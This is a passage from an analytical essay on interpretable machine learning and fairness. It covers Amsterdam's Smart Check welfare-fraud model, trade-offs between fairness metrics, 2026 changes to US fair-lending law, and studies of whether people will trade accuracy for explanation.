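Error rates are harder to check by reading the model. Suppose a city's welfare model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each recent change of address. A reviewer might find this reasonable, since people who move often have more paperwork to get wrong. But reading the model does not show whether foreign nationals move more often, or whether those who do really make more mistakes. To learn how often the model wrongly flags foreign nationals, the city has to know applicants' nationalities and investigate enough applications to find out which flags were wrong, and it could do both with a black box.

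Once a team has data on groups, an additive model does allow one useful calculation. Because the score is a sum, the gap between two groups' average scores is a sum as well:

average score in group 1 − average score in group 2 = sum over all inputs of (average of fⱼ in group 1 − average of fⱼ in group 2)

Suppose foreign nationals score 0.30 higher on average, with changes of address contributing 0.25, earlier benefits 0.10 and assets −0.05. The team then knows to examine changes of address first. This breakdown does not explain the gap in errors, since some of the difference in scores may be accurate.

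### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. A court stopped one of them, SyRI, in 2020. The national government had also wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigating. Flagged applications were not automatically refused, but investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated.

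The city chose an EBM with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They also dropped age and reduced the number of inputs in response to criticism from a council of benefit recipients and advocates they had consulted. The council still opposed the project, partly because it believed only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

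The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this data that could not be seen in the model's curves. The labels recorded caseworkers' opinions about which applications were "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

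The second problem changes what a score means. In data where half the cases need investigating, a score of 0.56 represents odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of all applicants need investigating, and the two populations are otherwise alike, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.096 to 1, a probability of roughly 9%. A cut-off that looks like "more likely than not" would then flag many people who have only about a 9% chance of having a problem.

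### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city had to decide what it meant by fair. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

false-positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

Officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected a measure based on how often flags are wrong because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

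Other measures give different answers. The table below converts the percentages Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model into numbers per 1,000 applicants. The last row follows from the published false-positive rates.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Not Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |

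The false-positive rate, the share of applicants who were flagged among those who did not need investigating, is 26% (137/530) for Dutch applicants and 44% (177/403) for the others. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 40% (137/346) for Dutch applicants and 33% (177/530) for the others. So the model treated non-Dutch applicants much worse by the first measure and somewhat better by the second.

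Neither result is a mistake. Let p be the share of a group that needs investigating, t the share of those people whom the model flags, and q the false discovery rate. The model correctly flags a share pt of the group. For each correct flag there are q/(1 − q) wrong ones, so dividing the wrong flags by the people who did not need investigating gives

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) × t

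In these data p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the city had given both groups a t of 59% and a q of one third, the false-positive rates would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 44% for the others. When p differs between groups, a model that makes both correct and wrong flags cannot equalise t, q and the false-positive rate.

A bad model can sometimes improve on several measures of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The formula only rules out reaching equality on all of the measures. The values of p also depend on human judgments about who needed investigating. If those judgments were biased, all of these measures are biased too.

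The first model looked fairer on the city's own measure than on the false-positive rate. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.7% against 13.7%), but among applicants with nothing wrong, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so fewer could be flagged by mistake.

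### Correcting the model

The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also checked the caseworkers' own decisions and found that caseworkers more often wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals.

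To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Each weight is usually the number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 260 of 400 non-Western applicants and 270 of 600 Western applicants in the data needed investigating, or 53% overall. If there were no link to nationality, 212 non-Western applicants (53% of 400) would have needed it, so each of the 260 gets a weight of 212/260, or 0.82.

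| | Needed investigating | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Western | 260 cases, weight 0.82 | 140 cases, weight 1.34 |
| Western | 270 cases, weight 1.18 | 330 cases, weight 0.85 |

After weighting, 53% of each group needs investigating, so inputs that only indicate nationality do not improve the model's predictions. These figures are hypothetical, but Amsterdam's weights had effects in the same directions.

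On the test data, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share wrongly flagged, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and people without children grew substantially too, because the developers had corrected only for nationality. The city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

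### The pilot

*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did.

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications (from April to July according to the register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

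Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations, and that the city could easily have raised it. A low cut-off does not obviously explain why the errors moved from one group to another. The weights had balanced a particular set of past cases, and new applicants may have differed from those cases.

The 22% gap may be partly due to chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points, so the 2.2-point difference could easily be luck. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the margin would be less than five points, so the 6.6-point difference would be unlikely to be luck.

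The project's managers wanted another year of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

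### What readability contributed

The EBM made Smart Check easier to discuss and inspect. The city gave several versions of the model to journalists, who could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. Critics could also object to particular inputs, though they could have done so almost as well with a list of a black box's inputs.

The important discoveries about fairness came from counting outcomes. The developers found the bias against non-Dutch applicants, and later its reversal, by reinvestigating flagged applications. Lighthouse Reports found the effect on parents from tables of results for each group. Its report *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Journalists could audit a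 black-box model in the same way.

Error rates are hard to compare when groups are small. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Five yes-or-no traits divide 1,600 applications into 32 groups averaging 50 applications, too few to measure most differences in error rates. A readable model could help the city choose which groups to check. If the model's curve for addresses is steep, for example, the city might look first at people who have recently left a partner or a shelter.

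Readability also could not correct biased labels, determine which definition of fairness to use, or make new applicants resemble earlier ones. Smart Check is only one project, and the city never built a black-box model for comparison, so it does not show whether a less readable model would have done better or worse.

### When simplicity makes a model less fair

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple models have a disadvantage of their own. They consider a decision-maker who ranks people and accepts a fixed number, such as a bank with money for 500 loans. They assume that people with identical full records are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. They also assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that the better a record is, the smaller that group's share of the people who have it. A simple model gives the same score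 to people with different records.

Under these assumptions, they prove that every simple model has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and more favourable to the disadvantaged group. An invented example with 1,000 applicants shows how this can happen.

| Credit history | Rent paid on time | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Share who repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
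| Long | Yes | 320 | 80 | 96% |
| Short | Yes | 60 | 40 | 92% |
| Long | No | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Short | No | 120 | 280 | 40% |

If the bank looks only at credit history, it lends to the 500 people with a long history. Of these, 434 repay and 130 are disadvantaged. It overlooks 100 good borrowers who have a short history but always paid their rent. Suppose it accepts those 100 first and fills the other 400 places at random from people with a long history. This one extra condition improves both results, since about 439 borrowers repay and 144 are disadvantaged.

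Using a simpler model also gives the bank a reason to discriminate. Among people with a long credit history, 90% of the advantaged group repay, compared with 78% of the disadvantaged group, because more people in the disadvantaged group have missed rent payments. A bank that ignores rent could therefore predict repayment better by counting membership of the disadvantaged group against applicants. If it used both credit history and rent payments, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions.

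The theorem shows that some more complex model is better on both counts, but the most accurate one may not be. If the bank lends to everyone who paid rent on time, 476 people repay but only 120 of the borrowers are disadvantaged, fewer than under the simple rule. The better model may also have to use group membership. If a rule treats all applicants alike and picks at random, any refinement that ignores group membership moves people with better records ahead, and by assumption fewer of them are disadvantaged. Only a rule that favours disadvantaged applicants with good records can then improve both results, and lenders generally may not use race or sex this way.

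The assumption about identical records is also doubtful in practice. Missed payments may be recorded more thoroughly for some groups than for others, and Amsterdam's labels depended on caseworkers' opinions. The result applies most clearly to short trees and to scores with few inputs. An EBM with many inputs groups far fewer people together, because it gives most of them different scores.

### What fair decision trees cost

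Jo and colleagues measured how much accuracy a short tree gives up when it has to be fair. Their method searches for the tree that makes the most correct predictions without exceeding a limit on the gap between groups:

maximise correct predictions, subject to | rate₁ − rate₂ | ≤ δ

The rates can be the share of each group that receives a positive prediction, each group's false-positive rate, or another pair the team wants to equalise. A δ of 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points.

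They tested trees with up to three levels of questions on three public datasets, each with one protected trait: race in COMPAS records, sex in census records used to predict income, and age in German credit records. They compared the trees with more complex models, including random forests and neural networks, that had been adjusted for fairness by other methods. When the gap between groups was the same, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the tree. On the German records, a random forest was about six points ahead of a tree with two levels, and on COMPAS a neural network was about three points ahead.

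The trees' one advantage was that they reached gaps close to zero on all three datasets, which the other methods rarely did. However, a tree that makes the same prediction for everyone also has no gap. On COMPAS, the trees' accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%, and the bottom of that range is no better than guessing that nobody will be arrested again, so some of the fairest trees may have been of little use.

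The 4.2-point loss of accuracy is larger than most comparisons on tabular data have found, probably because a tree with at most eight end points is a very restrictive model. Jo and colleagues did not test an EBM or a points score. Because the search was slow, they trained the trees for the census data on 2,700 records, while the other methods used many more, and some of the deeper trees were unfinished at the three-hour limit. The figure is a reasonable estimate for very short trees but weak evidence about readable models in general.

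### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A bank can sometimes narrow a gap between groups without giving up accuracy. Often many models, together called the Rashomon set, fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may treat groups more equally than others. The bank could train 200 additive models with different inputs and settings, discard those more than half a point less accurate than the best, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. Jo and colleagues' method does something similar in a single step if the bank runs it with several values of δ and compares the results.

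The bank should confirm the result on fresh data. Suppose it measures false-positive rates of around 20% on 1,000 women and 1,000 men who repaid. The margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 percentage points, so the smallest of many measured gaps will usually be small partly by chance. Smart Check's reversal shows that a gap closed on old data may not stay closed on new data.

The size of the gap also does not show how it came about. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to make an algorithm select equal numbers of men and women. Many of them have nothing to do with why people want equality. For example, a bank could equalise its false-positive rates by wrongly refusing more men, which would not help any woman.

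A readable model helps here because it shows reviewers differences that outcome data alone would not. If two candidate models have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups, a reviewer can still see that one has a flattened curve for postcode while the other has an odd penalty for applicants aged 40 to 45.

### US credit law in late 2026

For decades, US rules gave lenders a legal reason to look for a more equal model of the same accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hurt a protected group, even without intending to discriminate (disparate-impact liability). The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless less discriminatory means could have met that need as well. A more equal model that was just as accurate would have been good evidence against a lender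 that ignored it.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the Act's text prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and does not mention effects. The agency also worried that, to avoid liability, lenders would consider race or sex when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Several critics said that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

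The rule took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The old standard still applies to many loans. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* explains that the Fair Housing Act still allows such claims for credit secured on a home, and that state laws are unchanged. The credit lines in the FICO data are secured on homes, so a bank offering them still has a legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model. Under federal law, it has much less reason to do so for credit cards, car loans or personal loans.

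Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act either. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

The new rule may even make some searches risky. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait if the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. Someone could argue that a bank breaks this rule if it picks a model because the model approves more women. The bank could reply that it only removed an unnecessary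 obstacle and that the model treats men and women with the same record alike.

A regulator that has to prove intent will need to know why the lender chose each input, not just the model's error rates. The lender's internal records are more likely to show this than the model is. A readable model would still help, because the regulator could see which inputs had effects large enough to ask about.

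## Do people accept a less accurate model that can explain itself?

Molnar's guess that explanations increase public acceptance is untested but reasonable, since an applicant who knows why a bank refused her may be more willing to accept the decision. But if the bank's interpretable model makes more mistakes than a black box would, she may object to those too. People say in surveys they want explanations, but when they have to choose between explanation and accuracy, they lean towards the more accurate system, most clearly in medicine.

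### How much people value an explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, assuming it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were similar whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person.

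Two larger samples, which resembled the US and UK populations in age, sex and ethnicity, gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. People rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher for uses that distribute something scarce. Nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so the two effects can't be separated in these samples. Another study separated them by varying the details of a single use, such as whether the flu was deadly and whether vaccine was in short supply. In that study, high stakes raised ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity raised them by 0.49.

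People still wanted explanations from very accurate systems. When 261 people rated the importance of explanations for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. However, none of these questions asked people to give anything up for an explanation, so it was easy to say that explanations were important.

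### When explanation costs accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability using a slider. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative US sample of 1,344.

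The published statistics imply that answers in the larger sample had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 59% would lean towards accuracy and 41% towards explanation.

High stakes and scarcity made people favour accuracy slightly more, although the same conditions had also made them rate explanations as more important. This may be because people want both an explanation and a correct answer more when a decision matters more, but their desire for a correct answer increases faster.

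But the effects were tiny in the representative sample, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The standardised effects were 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. A further experiment did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, and it found no detectable effect of scarcity. High stakes therefore do not seem to make people favour explanation over accuracy, but the results are weaker evidence that high stakes make people care much more about accuracy.

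The slider also offered an unrealistic choice. No supporter of interpretable models proposes a loan model that is completely explainable but never right, which would be useless. In the invented bank example, the choice was between error rates of 12.0% and 12.6%. Someone who moved the slider towards accuracy might still accept an extra 0.6 percentage points of error for a model she could read, but her answer doesn't show whether she would.

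The wording may also have favoured accuracy. The instructions defined a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and a more explainable AI as one whose decisions people can understand better. They mentioned a harm from low accuracy but none from low explainability. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the emphasis on mistakes may have inflated the preference for accuracy.

### Two juries in England

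Citizens' juries avoid some of these problems because members of the public have time to question experts and discuss an issue before voting. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two such juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The juries were held in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019. Each lasted five days and had 18 jurors, chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanation, then considered three systems.

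| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: rules written by human experts | 75%, worse than a human expert | Full |
| B: random forest | 85%, similar to a human expert | Which inputs matter, but not how |
| C: deep neural network | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

The organisers chose these accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to represent real systems. Across both juries, the votes were:

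| Scenario | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Prioritising patients for a kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering minor offenders rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke scenario, jurors thought that a fast and accurate diagnosis would save lives and that an explanation could come later. They had heard that stroke patients do not usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. In the kidney transplant scenario, they wanted to avoid wasting an organ on a patient whose body would reject it. One group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know she has won but not the order in which the balls came out. Jurors still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions.

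Explanations seemed more useful in the other two scenarios because people could act on them. A rejected job applicant could improve her skills or challenge the decision, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about bias, since hiring and policing records contain more subjective judgments than medical scans do. Accuracy seemed to matter less in recruitment, where jurors doubted that there was a single best person for the job. For some jurors, bias was a reason to prefer the neural network, because it might remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

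Jurors also judged AI by what they expected of people. According to *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator that helped commission the juries, only one juror thought an AI decision needed explaining where a human would not normally explain it, and none wanted explanations in every context.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues would require an interpretable model for allocating scarce dialysis machines, but only one of the 36 jurors in the kidney vote chose the fully explained system for a similar decision. The vote cannot settle whether patients are owed reasons, but it is evidence that the public does not always demand them when patients compete for treatment. Thirteen jurors thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation in this case, so at least ten of them must have voted for the neural network anyway.

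Jurors in the criminal justice scenario liked the idea of an officer who would talk to the offender and consider signs of remorse, so some of their objections were not really about explanation. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports similar views from workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and handled morally complex judgments badly. They valued what the paper calls negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. A points score is easier to read than a neural network but no more flexible, so publishing one would not satisfy someone who wants an official to hear her circumstances.

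### What the jury votes leave open

System B used a random forest, which remains a black box even with a list of its important inputs, because the list does not show how the model combines them. In recruitment, 29 of the 36 jurors therefore chose one of the black-box systems. Their options did not include an additive model or a points score learned from data.

The gaps in accuracy were also much larger than researchers usually find on tabular data. B makes 100 more mistakes than C in every 1,000 cases, and A makes 200 more. The 28 jurors who accepted such a loss in criminal justice would presumably accept a loss of one percentage point. A juror who refused to give up ten points for an explanation of a stroke diagnosis might also have given up one, but the juries did not consider a gap that small.

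The ICO admits that the design may have biased jurors towards accuracy. The organisers said little about whether the systems would remain accurate in unfamiliar conditions, and their questions encouraged jurors to imagine the majority who receive a correct decision. At later discussions with industry, some participants asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. System C would misdiagnose one patient in 20, and those patients may have the most use for an explanation.

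The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the others they heard from a recruiter and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. Van der Veer and colleagues note that this may have affected the comparison.

Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI. The survey did not ask them to give up accuracy, so part of the difference from the juries may come from what the question asked. But doctors also have to answer for their decisions and explain them to patients, which gives them reasons to want a model they understand.

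### A larger test of the difference between settings

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) gave 468 people a similar choice online. Each person imagined selecting a system for an organisation from options with the same three accuracy levels as in the juries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four settings: eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or rehabilitation for offenders.

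Across all four settings, people split almost evenly among the three systems. They favoured accuracy more in medicine, as the jurors had. The researchers' fitted model puts the share choosing the most accurate system at about 43% for eye disease, 31% for rehabilitation, and 29% for hiring and credit. The experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so most of the disagreement was between individuals in the same setting. People who generally trusted automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

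The direction of the difference therefore seems fairly reliable, but its size does not. Support for the unexplained system in medicine was 86% and 92% in the juries, about twice as high as in the online study. This may be because the juries considered stroke, which is an emergency, while the online study concerned the risk of developing an eye disease, which leaves more time for questions. The jurors also had days to hear evidence, whereas the online participants spent about two minutes on average making their choice.

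The credit result is the most relevant to a bank. If the model's estimate is right, about seven in ten people would give up at least ten points of accuracy for a partial or full explanation. Most of them did not choose such systems professionally, and none would have to pay for the bad loans.

### Whose acceptance?

Surveys of the general public mostly record the views of people who will never be subject to a particular system's decisions. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, found that people who are subject to a system's decisions can want something different from everyone else. They studied a trade-off between speed and accuracy, so their results do not show how much people value explanations.

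In the first of three studies, 987 Americans compared an official who took eight weeks to decide a welfare application with an AI that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, saving a week made up for 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. In a second study of 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them receiving the benefit Universal Credit, it made up for five points. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as the official, the average UK rating was 45.4, slightly in favour of the official.

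Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. When non-claimants tried to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK study paid for accurate guesses. UK claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

Part of the reason may be that claimants care less about speed. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as other people did, but cared about wrongful rejections almost as much. A government that advertises an AI system's faster decisions may therefore please taxpayers more than claimants.

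In the UK study, telling people that claimants could appeal to a human official made no clear difference to their willingness to use the AI. An explanation might help more than an appeal, but Dong and colleagues did not test one. In Amsterdam, the council of benefit recipients opposed Smart Check even though its model was readable.

Errors also seemed to damage trust more than speed improved it. The UK participants said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced officials with each version of the AI. Accuracy losses correlated at about 0.4 with lost trust, while speed gains correlated at only 0.2 to 0.25 with keeping it. An agency that chose a noticeably less accurate model to win public trust could therefore lose more trust through the extra mistakes than it gained through the explanations.

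### From attitudes to use

All these participants judged imaginary systems. Nussberger and colleagues chose to study attitudes because governments were making policy before many people had encountered systems that differed in interpretability. But what people say about a system in advance may not reliably predict what they do once it affects them.

The few results on behaviour are mixed. In a study cited by Nussberger and colleagues, people who found a joke-recommending AI opaque avoided relying on it, even when they knew that it outperformed humans. Yet in the apartment experiments described earlier, people who could see a simple model's weights followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box. Neither result applies well to loans or parole, where the person affected does not choose whether to rely on the model.

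Acceptance takes other forms in those cases. A refused applicant can complain, appeal, apply elsewhere or give up. Dong and colleagues warn that a badly balanced welfare system could discourage people from applying because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. A bank could measure some of these responses by sending half its refused applicants a standard notice and the other half the full points score, then counting complaints, successful appeals and new applications over the next year.

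Complaints could rise even as the bank's decisions improved. If the full score helped people find errors in their records, complaints and successful appeals would both increase. The bank might see this as lower acceptance.

### Acceptance without good reason

Trust is warranted when it depends on what a system does, so that people would trust the system less if it worked badly. People can accept a decision without this kind of trust. Suppose a bank's black-box model rejects a woman's application mainly because of her postcode, but the post-hoc explanation she receives is that her accounts are too new. She may find this sensible and decide to wait two years, accepting the decision because the explanation hid the reason she would have contested.

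Data scientists at the ICO's discussions with industry worried that an explanation might misrepresent a decision to appease someone instead of justifying it truthfully. Other participants pointed out that people also give explanations that make themselves look good. Some feared that a very detailed explanation could increase distrust by revealing how complicated the process was. An organisation that cares only about acceptance therefore has a reason to keep its explanations short and reassuring, even if they are incomplete.

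Hunsicker and colleagues found that people's trust in a system can change with how its performance is described, even when the performance is the same. They gave some people the systems' accuracy rates and others the error rates, such as 95% correct or 5% wrong. The wording did not clearly affect which system people chose, but those who read about accuracy thought their chosen system more competent and trusted it slightly more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

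People also rated the more transparent systems as easier to understand, by about three quarters of a point from C to B and again from B to A. They had read only a short description of each system and had never seen it explain a decision, so the ratings did not measure how well they understood it. Some of them may have chosen transparency because they already expected to understand the system. A bank could get similar ratings for a model just by describing it as transparent.

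Claims that a system is too complex to understand can also mislead people. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case where administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand. Anyone who had seen the formula could have asked who chose its rules.

A true explanation may even lower acceptance when the model's calculation is hard to defend. Applicants would have had good reason to object if they had seen how the credit score from around 1980 awarded points for time at an address.

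A team can test whether its explanations lead people to trust the model only when they should by planting a fault in one version of it. Suppose both versions explain their decisions, and 70% of people accept decisions from the sound one and 68% from the faulty one. The explanations would be persuading people without helping them notice the fault. If acceptance of the faulty model fell to 30%, people would be using the explanations to judge it, unless the fault was obvious from the decisions alone. To check for that, the team would need another group that saw the same decisions without explanations.

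## How practitioners weigh the criteria

Most people a model is used to assess have no part in choosing it. Developers choose it together with managers, compliance staff and the professionals who will use the predictions. These practitioners give clear reasons for wanting to understand their models, but there is much less evidence of how much accuracy they give up to do so.

### What developers said in 2020

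For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and social media. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. They began with their own industry contacts, invited those who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain models to others, and asked them to suggest more people. This recruitment method would have missed most developers who never think about interpretability.

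For these developers, interpretability mattered before they had a model. Those in finance asked business analysts which inputs made sense. In heavily regulated industries, some worked with auditors on a document that explained each input and why using it was legal. A data engineer at a bank said designing the inputs with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust later.

Once they started building, the developers compared many models, including older versions already in use. Many called this essential, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for it. That suggests few of these companies were using anything like a Pareto front. Many developers had tried post-hoc methods and felt uneasy about them. One got very different explanations from LIME each time he ran it. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he still regarded them as estimates.

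After launch, users wanted explanations. Doctors using a lung cancer model almost always asked for the reasons behind a prediction. Another developer learned that doctors wanted the output related to the five things they always check, rather than a ranking of 200 inputs. At banks, sales staff were often more eager than applicants to know why the model had refused a loan, because the staff wanted to turn refusals into approvals.

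Few of the accounts describe trading accuracy for interpretability. A data scientist who modelled which users would return to a social media service mainly wanted to learn what brought them back, so he needed the model to be accurate only "to some extent". Another data scientist, who worked on intensive care, doubted that hospital staff would ever use a black box, so for him interpretability was a minimum requirement, much like a cap in the constraint method.

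Interpretability could also let teams use more complex models. One data scientist spent years giving internal auditors and lawyers the plots and information they needed to understand his work. As they came to trust him, his team gained more freedom to choose types of model. Giving them that freedom may have been reasonable if his record was good, but trust in a team is weaker evidence about its latest model than inspecting the model itself. A design manager at another company warned that colleagues can become confident in AI just because everyone around them is.

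### A survey from 2026

Most of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed named legal compliance as a main reason for interpretability. In the survey that Moshkovitz and colleagues published in July 2026, only four of 43 respondents gave compliance as a goal, probably because 29 of the 43 worked in academia and only nine in industry.

Eighteen respondents had used an inherently interpretable model in the project they described, and nine of them had used nothing else. Seven of those nine said it had helped significantly, and two said moderately. The other 34 respondents had all used post-hoc methods, and 15 of them said these had helped significantly. This is only weak evidence in favour of interpretable models, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the two groups were equally satisfied. Even with interpretable models, three of the nine found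 it hard to explain results to end users.

The 43 respondents were not a random sample of developers. They answered questions about a recent project involving an explainability method, which excluded people who had never used one, and those who liked the methods may have been more willing to take part. Even if the sample had been random, the share of developers who use interpretable models could be anywhere from about 27% to 57%. The survey also had no question about how respondents had weighed accuracy against interpretability, so the 18 may have given up a lot of accuracy or none.

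### A procedure for a child welfare agency

*A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) describes step by step how a US agency could choose a model. Its example is a programme that tries to stop foster placements from breaking down and has room for 100 children a month. Each month a model would list the 100 children most likely to have to move within six months, and caseworkers would decide whom to refer. The example is illustrative and includes no results from trained models.

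The developers start with hundreds of candidate models: logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, each with many settings. Chor and colleagues also recommend a crude baseline, such as ranking children by one or two inputs, to show how much the modelling adds.

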